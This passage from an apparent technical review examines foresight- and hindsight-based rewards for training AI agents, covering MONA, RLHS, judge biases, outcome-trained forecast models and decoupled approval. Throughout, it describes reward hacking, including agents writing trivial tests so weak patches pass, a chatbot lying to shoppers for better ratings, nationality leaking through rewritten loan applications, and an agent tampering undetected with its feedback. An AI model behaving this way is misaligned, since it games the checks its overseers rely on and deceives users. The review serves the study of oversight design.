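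Longer reasoning had little effect on accuracy. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 points and raised that of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2 points. Both models reasoned longest about the decisions they judged least accurately, which suggests that they could detect difficult cases but lacked the information to resolve them.

These decisions were unusually hard. Pan and colleagues removed those that all their checking models could answer from the wording alone, and kept only those where the checkers agreed on the better direction after seeing the outcome. Ordinary steps may be easier to judge. Still, the forecasts were useless for steps whose benefit comes late, which are the steps where a foresight reward is most useful.

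Pan and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B as a judge. They told one copy of the model which direction was better and had it reason its way to that choice, then trained another copy to reproduce the reasoning without being told the answer. The judge's accuracy on decisions from new tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Adding the trained judge's choices to an agent's instructions as advice raised the agent's success rate on 41 coding tasks from 14.6% to 33.7%. Perfectly correct advice would have raised it to 39.0%.

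This shows that better judgement can help an agent, but the researchers didn't use that judgement as a reward. The advice also described turning points from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the agent may have benefited from knowing where the difficulties were as well as from the judge's choices.

### Choosing between research proposals

It often takes months to find out whether a research plan was worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, starting from questions behind real four-month projects. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. The model must pick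 the proposal that researcher preferred.

Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the weakest model scored about 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 scored 48% at the lowest reasoning effort and improved with more reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

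The estimate for human researchers is 77%. Two researchers had scored each proposal without discussing it with the first one. Baig and colleagues picked one of those two scores at random for each proposal, then checked how often the first researcher preferred the higher-scoring proposal. A more direct comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. Both figures apply to selected pairs with a clear favourite. Researchers who compared proposals for the same question agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, when pairs were not selected for confidence.

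*TASTE* measures a model's agreement with experts about proposals that nobody carried out. Si and colleagues found that experts' ratings of research ideas were very poor predictors of which ones would turn out well, so a model could score 100% on *TASTE* and still be a poor forecaster, and a model that disagrees with the experts might be right about the results.

Other tests compare models' predictions with later outcomes. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, tests whether models can predict from summaries which papers will gain citations faster. Models near the frontier at the time did badly, though the project's write-up expresses doubt that citations measure the quality of research choices. In a 2025 test by Wen and colleagues, a model predicts which of two research ideas will perform better in experiments, which is closer to what an overseer has to do.

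### Internal signs of being on the right track

A language model's internal activity may also contain information about its prospects that doesn't appear in its output. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such information in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and is told only whether each attempt succeeds. In the first paragraph after the player discovered the rule, they compared the model's activity before and after the word that satisfied the rule. They averaged the differences to get a direction, which they call the value axis. The more closely the model's activity aligns with this direction, the higher its estimate of how well things are going seems to be.

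The axis also worked outside the game. The model attempted 455 competition mathematics problems and was then asked whether each answer was correct. Just before it replied, the reading was higher on a random problem where it would express confidence than on a random one where it wouldn't more than 75% of the time. Readings also fell just before the model changed direction mid-solution. In programming problems, they were generally higher for correct code than for damaged code, though the difference was smaller for ordinary bugs than for scrambled lines.

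Jiang and colleagues then altered the model's activity directly. Pushing it towards high value made the model more likely to predict success, less likely to change direction, and briefer when explaining its code. Pushing it the other way had the opposite effects. So this signal seems to influence whether the model continues with its current approach.

However, the mathematics result concerns the model's stated confidence, which can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Afzal and colleagues that comes closer to forecasting. It found that a model's internal activity can indicate, before the model finishes reasoning, whether it will reach the correct answer.

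The signal also responds to things unrelated to success. The researchers trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. Afterwards, the preferred word had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When the models had to use the preferred word in variable names, they wrote fewer comments, as if they had become more confident in the program. The researchers did not train an agent with the value axis as a reward. An agent trained that way might learn to fill its work with whatever raises the reading, and an overseer that relied on the agent's own confidence would share its mistakes.

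### Biases that affect foresight

The judges in these experiments made some errors repeatedly, and an agent could learn to exploit them. In the simplest case, Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models whose preferences changed more tended to score worse. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers removes most of this error but doubles the number of queries.

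Giving too much weight to the request is a more serious problem for foresight-based rewards. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question behind it. Yet when both proposals came from the same question, the models based 42% of their explanations on the question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the same-question pairs.

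A MONA overseer always compares steps for the same task, so it is likely to have the same bias. If a customer has complained about one invoice, patching that invoice looks like the most direct response, and an overseer with this bias may prefer it to reproducing the fault.

Showing a model examples of good judgement doesn't reliably correct the problem. Baig and colleagues gave models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, which helped a few models. But the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. These would help a judge predict a rater's score, but not what will work.

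Judges may also give too much credit for visible activity. In Yao and colleagues' training experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol usually named useful criteria but often gave too much weight to secondary behaviour and too little to the main reason attempts failed. Adjusting only the criteria's weights to fit past results raised agreement with the tests from 66.4% to 72.9% on held-out pairs. The pairs used for fitting included the same attempts, so the gain might be smaller on entirely new ones.

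A rubric can instead be too coarse to separate attempts. One rival method checked finished attempts against a list of criteria for the task, and on 88.8% of Qwen's tasks at least two attempts tied for the top score. Yao and colleagues' early judge had such ties on only 3.0% of tasks at step 20, mainly because it wrote its criteria while comparing the attempts. In a trial on 100 tasks, showing the judge one attempt at a time lowered the success rate by an average of 3 points for Qwen and 4 for Nemotron.

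A developer can look for other biases by changing only a part of the record that shouldn't affect the score. The judge could score the same plan in confident and hesitant wording, or the same coding attempt with and without a pointless extra run of the tests. If the confident wording or the extra run consistently scores higher, training will teach the agent to sound confident or to run pointless tests.

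## Showing the overseer what happened next

An overseer who has to predict how useful a step will be may be too optimistic, and the agent then gets more reward than the step deserves. One remedy is to show the overseer how the step turned out before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend doing this with simulated outcomes, because they think relying on foresight teaches language models to mislead people. Farquhar and colleagues reply that predictions are safer for very capable future agents, since an agent rewarded for outcomes has a reason to arrange them. Each group has an experiment in which its own kind of feedback worked and the other kind failed.

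### Ratings that the agent can inflate

Liang and colleagues consider an AI system that advises someone who then acts on the advice. The conversation leaves the person in a state of mind $z$, which includes their beliefs about the world. What they do next, together with the true state of the world $s$, determines their expected utility $U(s,z)$. A person who rates the conversation as soon as it ends can use only their own beliefs $b$ about the world, and the result is the foresight value:

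$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\,[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

The hindsight value uses a separate model of the world, $P$, in place of the person's beliefs:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[\,U(s,z)\,]$$

The conversation affects both the foresight and hindsight values by changing what the person does. It also affects the foresight value by changing what the person expects, so the agent can raise its rating without improving the result. Liang and colleagues call such expectations influenceable predictions. Hindsight removes this opportunity as long as the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input.

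Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. After an honest answer the shopper buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. After a false answer the shopper is 95% sure that a television is suitable and buys it, so the foresight value is $0.95-0.05=0.90$. The television is unsuitable, so the hindsight value is −1. Training on immediate ratings therefore encourages the lie, while training on hindsight discourages it.

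Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to test this. A chatbot, Llama-2-7B, had the full details of three products, each with a price and eight features, and the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It chose one product or none, and it compared two conversations and picked the one it preferred. It made this comparison either right after the decision or after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met its requirement. The researchers fitted a reward model to 10,000 of these comparisons and trained the chatbot to earn high scores from it.

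They measured the shopper's real utility separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table also gives the shopper's satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
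| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while average utility fell to −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Utility fell less, to −0.51, when the chatbot learned directly from the fixed comparisons instead of trying out new replies during training.

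The last row of the table is the most surprising, because a small model simulates outcomes less accurately. Liang and colleagues explain that the small model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot can't exploit them.

Real people were also easy to please before they saw the outcome. In a study with 200 participants, half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Right after deciding, the two groups gave similar average ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the immediate-feedback group's average was 2.65 and the hindsight group's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for immediate feedback and 23% for hindsight.

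Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found related evidence in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used language models to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, the flagged ones received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it. Some people may simply want to hand over a decision, so the ratings don't show that all the approving users were misled. But people who regret following advice may never return to say so, which is a practical reason to simulate hindsight instead of waiting for it.

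### How outcomes let multi-step hacks back in

Farquhar and colleagues agree that an agent can inflate a forecast. They classify flattery as a single-step reward hack and say that MONA doesn't prevent it. They object to hindsight in tasks with several steps, and this objection follows from the theorem about what a MONA agent has an incentive to control.

The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity it directly affects. By a criterion that Everitt and colleagues published in 2021, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to the reward it is optimising. For the action at step $t$, the longest chains are

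$$\text{MONA:}\qquad a_t \to s_{t+1} \to r^A_t$$

$$\text{ordinary reinforcement learning:}\qquad a_t \to s_{t+1} \to s_{t+2} \to \cdots \to s_T \to r_T$$

MONA's chain leaves out every situation after $s_{t+1}$ but includes the approval $r^A_t$, which the agent can still gain by influencing.

Now suppose the overseer waits to see how the task ends and bases the approval on that:

$$a_t \to s_{t+1} \to s_{t+2} \to \cdots \to s_T \to r^A_t$$

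Training is still myopic, but every later situation is part of the chain again, so the agent can again have a reason to influence whoever acts in those situations. The diagram shows only that this incentive is possible, and its strength depends on the task.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task, where the agent rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality before deciding on it. Nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow does so only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

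$$0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$$

In the main experiment, another language model checked the rewritten application for references to nationality, and its rating served as the approval. The MONA agent earned a reward of about 0.4, and changing only the nationality on an application made no difference to its results. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards earned more but did much worse when the nationality changed, so it was evidently using the forbidden information.

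The researchers then changed only the source of the approval. A frozen decision-maker, a model that receives no further training, read the rewritten application and decided on the loan, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. MONA's training rule stayed in place, but nationality affected the decisions again. Although the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate, the agent could still learn to rewrite applications so that the model made the rewarded decision.

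A further analysis suggests why freezing the decision-maker isn't enough. The researchers gave a frozen model the applications rewritten by the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Early in training, the frozen model's decisions earned nearly as much as the agent's own, but later the agent's decisions earned more. So the hack at first worked on an untrained reader, and only later needed an agent that had learned both steps. Freezing the decision-maker prevents only the later version.

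### From pure prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues' six ways of constructing approval depend more and more on outcomes:

| Where the approval comes from | Undesired steps it can still reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well they could finish the task themselves | Steps that look more useful than they are |
| The overseer predicts how well the agent will finish | Steps that look more useful than they are |
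| A market or research team makes the prediction | Hacks that the predictors notice and the overseer doesn't |
| The overseer plays the task on, in a simulator or in reality | Hacks that the overseer may complete without noticing |
| The agent plays the task on in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| The agent plays the task on in reality | Every hack that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

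The loan experiment belongs in the fourth row, with the frozen decision-maker in the overseer's place. The invoicing repair shows how that row differs from the first. Suppose the agent writes the weak test, and the flawed final check accepts any patch that passes it. An overseer who sees that the test is weak repairs the program properly with probability 0.20. An overseer who trusts the test submits a patch that passes it and collects the full reward of 1. If the overseer trusts the test with probability $p$, playing the task on gives an average approval of

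$$0.20\,(1-p) + 1\cdot p = 0.20 + 0.80\,p$$

Reproducing the fault honestly gives 0.70. The weak test gives more once $p$ exceeds 0.625, so the agent gains by making its test look thorough.

An overseer who only predicts can make the same mistake, but the agent gains less from it. An overseer who mistakes the weak test for a good one will predict about 0.70, the value of a good test. The average approval is then $0.20+0.50\,p$, which never exceeds the approval for the honest step. Continuing the task gives the agent a higher reward because it includes the flawed final check, which scores the hack higher than any honest repair.

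With a perfect simulator, the construction in the fifth row would give the agent much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. If the simulator leaves something out, the agent has no reason to exploit the missing part, so an imperfect simulator can be safer than a perfect one. Farquhar and colleagues still think this construction loses most of MONA's benefit, and they point out that a developer could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

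The ordering rests on argument, and one experiment supports its middle rows. Farquhar and colleagues left the other rows to future work, and Heath lists both kinds of simulated outcome among the experiments still to be run in Camera Dropbox. Those results would be informative because Camera Dropbox has longer episodes than the two-step loan task.

### What each experiment takes for granted

The two results differ because the researchers made a different part of each task unreliable. In the shop, the outcome was trustworthy but the shopper giving the rating was badly informed. In the loan task, the overseer was checking for the right problem but the recorded outcome was biased. If the loan decisions counted as correct had not depended on nationality, letting the task play out would have given the agent no reason to pass nationality along. If the shopper had been able to read the product details,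 an immediate rating would probably have caught the false answers.

Liang and colleagues' comparison therefore changes two things at once. Their simulated hindsight shows the shopper what happened, which also reveals a fact the chatbot already knew. Testing an evaluator who had the product details but saw no outcome would separate the two effects. If that evaluator's ratings also produced an honest chatbot, the problem with immediate feedback would be that the shopper lacks information, which a MONA overseer could look up before rating.

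The number of steps also matters. The shopper rates the conversation as a whole, so the chatbot has no separately rewarded early step that it could use to make a later one look successful. A different chatbot might first help the shopper write a list of requirements and then recommend a television. The simulated outcome shows whether the television meets the list. If that outcome also determines the approval for writing the list, the chatbot will learn to write undemanding lists, much as the repairing agent learns to write weak tests. An overseer who judges the list before seeing the outcome can ask whether it covers what the shopper needs.

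Liang and colleagues' defence of imperfect simulators also depends on the kind of task. Nothing a chatbot writes can change a television's resolution, so the simulator doesn't need to read the conversation. But when an agent edits a program, the simulator has to read the new code to predict what the program will do, so its errors can depend on what the agent wrote. A misleading comment in the code might fool the simulator as easily as an overseer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with several stages will need more adaptive forms of simulation.

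The two sides even give opposite advice on how far ahead to look. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees $N$ steps of consequences, the measured difference in utility between two policies is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is about 6.3 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 50. Longer hindsight is therefore more accurate, provided the rewards the evaluator sees are the ones that matter. In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, each additional step is something else for the agent to influence.

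Hindsight can also miss harm that has no visible consequences. In the study with real shoppers, those who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly put someone off a suitable product, the mistake would have gone uncorrected, because the shopper would never have learned that the product suited them.

### Showing facts without rewarding outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues propose keeping approval based on predictions and dealing with single-step hacks separately. For those hacks, they would use scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people judge AI work they would struggle to judge alone. Their diagram suggests more specific ways to give the overseer some of the benefits of hindsight.

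One option is to show the overseer every relevant fact that the agent's action can't change. Doing so creates no new incentive for the agent. For example, whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the chatbot replies. Likewise, an overseer rating the repairing agent could have a list of old invoices with their correct totals from the start.

The overseer could also see an action's immediate result. The agent already has an incentive to control that result, so showing it doesn't lengthen the chain. In the repair task, the overseer could run the new test on the broken program. The test will fail if it reproduces the fault, so if it passes, as a test of one easy invoice would, the overseer will know that it doesn't. What counts as immediate depends on how much the agent can do in one step, and Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep steps small enough for the overseer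 to evaluate accurately.

Neither measure helps with consequences that appear only many steps later. To predict those, an overseer could study how earlier episodes ended before rating new ones, but any hacks that succeeded in those episodes could then distort its forecasts.

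## Training a foresight model on past outcomes

A log of finished attempts is often the easiest source of forecasts. A developer can train a foresight model on the log to predict, from the work so far, whether an attempt will succeed, and then use the model's predictions to reward a new agent's steps. The model needs no human ratings, and it gives its forecast before the new step has had any consequences. But if earlier agents cheated to get some of the recorded successes, the model will learn to predict success for cheating.

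### Labels from repeated completions

A log records how each attempt ended, but not which steps helped. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled each step of a mathematics solution by having a language model finish the solution from that point eight times. A soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them does. The paper used hard labels for training because they were convenient, although they make good and bad steps harder to tell apart. If each completion succeeds with probability $p$, the hard label is 1 with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 83% even when $p=0.20$.

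Training on the scores still raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH set. Training on scores from a model that judged only finished solutions raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%.

*SCAN* (2025) points out that such labels depend on the model that completes the solutions, whose mistakes can make a correct step look wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that the labels differed greatly from human judgements of correctness, regardless of how capable the completing model was or how many completions it made. This is less of a problem for foresight rewards, which should measure later usefulness rather than correctness. The completing model's success rate is a fair forecast if the model follows the right continuation policy and the final answers are graded properly.

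Completing an attempt eight times from every step takes a lot of resources when an agent has to operate real software. It takes fewer to label every step with the final result of its own attempt and let the model average over many similar attempts. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes this method as making better use of the data but giving less accurate estimates.

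### Critics that predict success

Many reinforcement learning programs already train a critic, a model that predicts the return from each situation. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can also tell good actions from bad ones. They sampled several actions in the same situation, played each one out several times, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. The ranking got worse the further a decision was from the end of the task, and it was close to chance for the most distant decisions, where an agent most needs foresight.

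Their method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output: the probability $p_t$ that the attempt will succeed. It learns this from the final result of each attempt. The credit for a step adds up the changes in $p$ from that step onwards, with a weight $\lambda$ that makes later changes count for less:

$$A_t = (p_{t+1}-p_t) + \lambda\,(p_{t+2}-p_{t+1}) + \lambda^2(p_{t+3}-p_{t+2}) + \cdots$$

The actual result, 1 or 0, replaces the last $p$. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the credit is the result minus $p_t$. With $\lambda = 0$, the credit is just the immediate change in the forecast. This version is closest to a foresight reward.

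That version, which counted only the immediate change, did much worse than the full method. With the model Qwen3-8B, it scored 39.75% against 51.75% on BFCL-v4, a test of calling software functions. On AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps, it scored 31.14% against 49.12%. Training without success forecasts scored 43.25% on BFCL-v4 and 39.91% on AppWorld, so the immediate forecasts seem to have lowered performance. These forecasts were added to ordinary return-based training, so a myopic agent might respond differently, but the result is discouraging for critics as a source of foresight.

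### Credit assigned in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how often an action occurs in successful attempts with how often it occurs overall. When attempts either succeed or fail, this ratio equals the action's chance of success divided by the average chance:

$$\frac{P(a \mid s,\ \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q_\pi(s,a)}{V_\pi(s)}$$

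For example, if reproducing the fault leads to a repair 70% of the time and the average opening does so 55% of the time, the ratio is 1.27. An action with a ratio above 1 gets extra credit.

A language agent hardly ever produces exactly the same action twice, so simple counting doesn't work. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that the original method trained a separate model to estimate the numerator. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model instead. They add the successful outcome to its prompt, measure the probability it now assigns to each action, and compare that with the average over the attempt. This takes about 8% of the training time, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, it shortened the average attempt from about 7.8 steps to 5.8.

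*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that differently worded searches for the same fact get similar lists. A step scores highly if it resembles the steps of successful attempts more than it resembles the agent's usual steps.

All three studies trained Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed, or of questions it answered correctly. PPO is a standard method with a critic, and GRPO has no critic and gives every step in an attempt the same credit:

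| Study | Task | PPO | GRPO | Best rival | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.4 | 77.6 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 24.0 | 49.1 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
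| Jiang and colleagues | SearchQA (questions needing web search) | 40.5 | 39.5 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | TextCraft (a crafting game) | 89 | 87 | 89 | 93 |

The new methods beat PPO and GRPO in every comparison, often by a wide margin, but they beat the best competing methods by about 4 points at most. Tan and colleagues' lead is too small to be conclusive, although a version of their method that spreads credit over neighbouring steps reached 96.9% on ALFWorld.

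These agents also learned from the final result of each attempt, so none of them had MONA's protection. Jiang and colleagues removed the final result in one further test, on the search task with a 3-billion-parameter model. The agent learned only from step scores based on a fixed set of successes by the untrained model, and each score adjusted only its own step. It performed only slightly worse than with the final results included. This setup is close to MONA with an outcome-trained foresight model, and it shows that such a model can train a useful agent. The researchers did not check for reward hacks in this test.

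### How a hack gets into the forecast

Suppose a developer has a log of 1,000 attempts at repairing programs. The environment records a success whenever the patch passes the agent's own tests, and someone later finds out which repairs truly worked:

| First step | Attempts | Recorded successes | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write trivial tests | 100 | 95 | 30 |
| Write thorough tests | 900 | 540 | 540 |

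A foresight model fitted to the recorded successes scores trivial tests at 0.95 and thorough tests at 0.60. A myopic agent trained on these scores learns to write trivial tests. If its later steps go as they did in the log, its recorded success rate rises from 63.5% to 95% while its true success rate falls from 57% to 30%.

The log contains the reward for passing trivial tests, and the foresight model includes that reward in the score for writing them. The agent therefore gets a high score for writing bad tests, even though training never passes a later reward back to the first step. This turns a two-step hack into a single-step one, which MONA doesn't prevent. The agent still gains nothing by influencing what happens after it writes its tests, so the proof about its incentives holds.

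Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA's ban on observed consequences rules out *Math-Shepherd*'s method. A model fitted to old attempts technically complies with that ban, since it scores a new action without using that action's consequences. Their experiment with outcome-based approval used rollouts directly, so how strongly a fitted model would reward hacks is still an open question.

Hindsight credit has the same weakness. Trivial tests begin 10% of the attempts but 15% of the recorded successes, a ratio of 1.50, while thorough tests have a ratio of 0.94. With the true successes, the ratios would be 0.53 for trivial tests and 1.05 for thorough ones.

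Collecting more attempts of the same kind only makes the figure of 0.95 more precise. A less capable foresight model might be safer here. If it couldn't tell trivial tests from thorough ones, it would score both at 0.635, and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

### Whose attempts are in the log

If the log comes from earlier agents, it contains the hacks those agents found. Even a hack that agents rarely tried can get a high score if it usually succeeded, because the score depends on its success rate. Attempts by agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning are especially risky, since that training encourages multi-step hacks.

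Human attempts are probably safer to train on. A person who starts with trivial tests may still try to repair the program properly, so perhaps only 45% of those attempts would be recorded as successes, and attempts that start with thorough tests would still have a higher recorded success rate. But people also take shortcuts when someone measures their work, and a log of human repairs contains little evidence about steps that only an agent would take.

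The riskiest log comes from the agent in training. Suppose that at first the agent rarely exploits its trivial tests, so they lead to a recorded success only 55% of the time. The foresight model then favours thorough tests. But the agent still writes trivial tests occasionally, and when it does, its patching step earns an immediate reward for passing them. It gradually learns to write patches that do nothing else. If the developer refits the foresight model to the agent's latest attempts, the scores might change like this:

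| Foresight model fitted to | Trivial tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts before training | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Attempts after one round | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Attempts after two rounds | 0.95 | 0.60 |

After the first refit, the agent starts to prefer trivial tests. It then gets more practice at exploiting them, which raises their score again at the next refit. Each refit therefore brings the training closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, as refreshed forecasts tend to do. Without the refits, the score for trivial tests would have stayed at 0.55. SCALE's critic learns from the agent's new attempts throughout training, so a myopic agent rewarded by such a critic would be at risk of the same loop.

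### Keeping gamed outcomes out

Freezing the data before training stops the loop, because the new agent's outcomes never affect the forecasts. The forecasts still reflect all the old outcomes, including any hacks. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that freezing need not reduce performance much. On the search task, their fixed set of successes did better than a constantly updated one with the 3-billion-parameter model (39.2% against 37.5%) and about as well with the larger model (43.9% against 44.1%). But over a long training run, a frozen model may have to make predictions about situations that its data never covered.

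Old hacks have to be removed by checking the recorded successes. In the log of 1,000 attempts, 65 of the 635 recorded successes are false. If auditors catch a fraction $c$ of these, the score for trivial tests becomes

$$0.95 - 0.65\,c$$

and thorough tests take the lead once $c$ exceeds 0.54. Auditors could start with a random sample: checking 64 successes would turn up six or seven false ones, all of which began with trivial tests, and the auditors could then check the rest of that group. The foresight model would still learn from the true successes and from every false one the auditors missed.

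Heath's learned overseer, fitted to separate labels for intended and hacked behaviour, is a small test of this remedy. It produced no hacking, but also very little of the intended work. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger warning. In its simulated 3D world, an agent collects apples and receives feedback that depends on the distance between two blocks, which it can push to improve its score. The researchers trained a detector on labelled examples of this tampering, and it caught every case by an agent not used in its training. But when they used the detector to penalise an agent during ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being detected. Auditors therefore need to keep checking new behaviour, even if the foresight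 model stays fixed.

In the same study, the overseer was a network that had already learned action values from true rewards in a version of the task where tampering was impossible. A myopic agent trained on this network's scores with a policy-gradient method earned 13.4 points per episode, compared with 14.8 for an agent given the true rewards and 1.0 for an ordinary agent that could tamper. So a foresight model fitted to trustworthy outcomes can train a capable agent, at least in a simple world where the developer can collect such outcomes.

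A developer could also have a person or a prompted language model make the forecasts, and use outcomes only to correct their average. Suppose an honest overseer scores trivial tests at 0.30 and thorough tests at 0.60, which averages 0.57 over the log. The recorded average is 0.635, so the developer adds 0.065 to every forecast. This single correction adds almost no information about outcomes, and thorough tests still score higher than trivial ones. A separate correction for each kind of test would return the scores to 0.95 for trivial tests and 0.60 for thorough ones.

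Choosing between overseers by their accuracy on recorded outcomes is also dangerous. On the gamed log, the honest overseer has an average squared error of 0.263, which is worse than both the fitted model's 0.221 and the 0.232 from a constant forecast of 0.635. SCALE reduces the weight of its success forecasts when they are inaccurate, and gives them none if they do worse than a constant guess. This improved its results by 3 to 4 points on BFCL-v4 and AppWorld, but on the gamed log the same rule would give the honest overseer no weight. SCALE also trains its critic on individual outcomes, so those results don't test a correction to the average alone.

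### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Uesato and colleagues' main proposal, decoupled approval, protects the rating from the influence of the action being rated. In each situation, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the overseer to rate the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to its rating.

Suppose that carrying out $a$ tampers with the feedback and adds an amount $c$ to whatever rating arrives. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the honest rating, the average change to the policy is proportional to

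$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The effect of tampering cancels out because $c$ depends on $a$, which the agent picked independently of $k$, so tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally on average. The effect no longer cancels out if an action can raise its own rating more than the ratings of other actions, for instance by persuading the overseer that this particular action is good.

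In the apple-collecting task, the ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Myopic agents trained on approval tampered in 18% or 26%, depending on the learning algorithm, and decoupling reduced these rates to 6% and 12%. The agent trained on true rewards, which had nothing to gain from tampering, still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement therefore came from myopic training and the rest from decoupling, though each figure averages only two training runs.

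Decoupling also makes it harder to base a rating on what happened next, because the agent never carries out the action being rated. The overseer has to imagine the result, which Uesato and colleagues acknowledge may be more difficult. But decoupling doesn't undo the influence of past outcomes on the overseer's forecasts. An overseer model fitted to the gamed log will still rate trivial tests at 0.95 and thorough tests at 0.60, whichever action the agent carries out.

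## Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Even if an overseer's forecasts are right on average, the forecast for the top-rated step is usually too high. Every forecast contains some error, and a step is more likely to be rated highest if the error raises its forecast. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*: a manager who always picks the project with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average.

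Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of step $i$ and $f_i$ its forecast. Let $i^*$ be the step with the highest forecast and $j$ the step that is truly best. Then

$$f_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; f_{i^*} - v_j \;\ge\; f_j - v_j$$

because no step is worth more than $j$ and no forecast is higher than $f_{i^*}$. The choice of $j$ doesn't depend on the forecasts, so the right-hand side averages zero if the forecasts are unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the overestimate for the chosen step, therefore can't average less than zero.

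### How large the overestimate is

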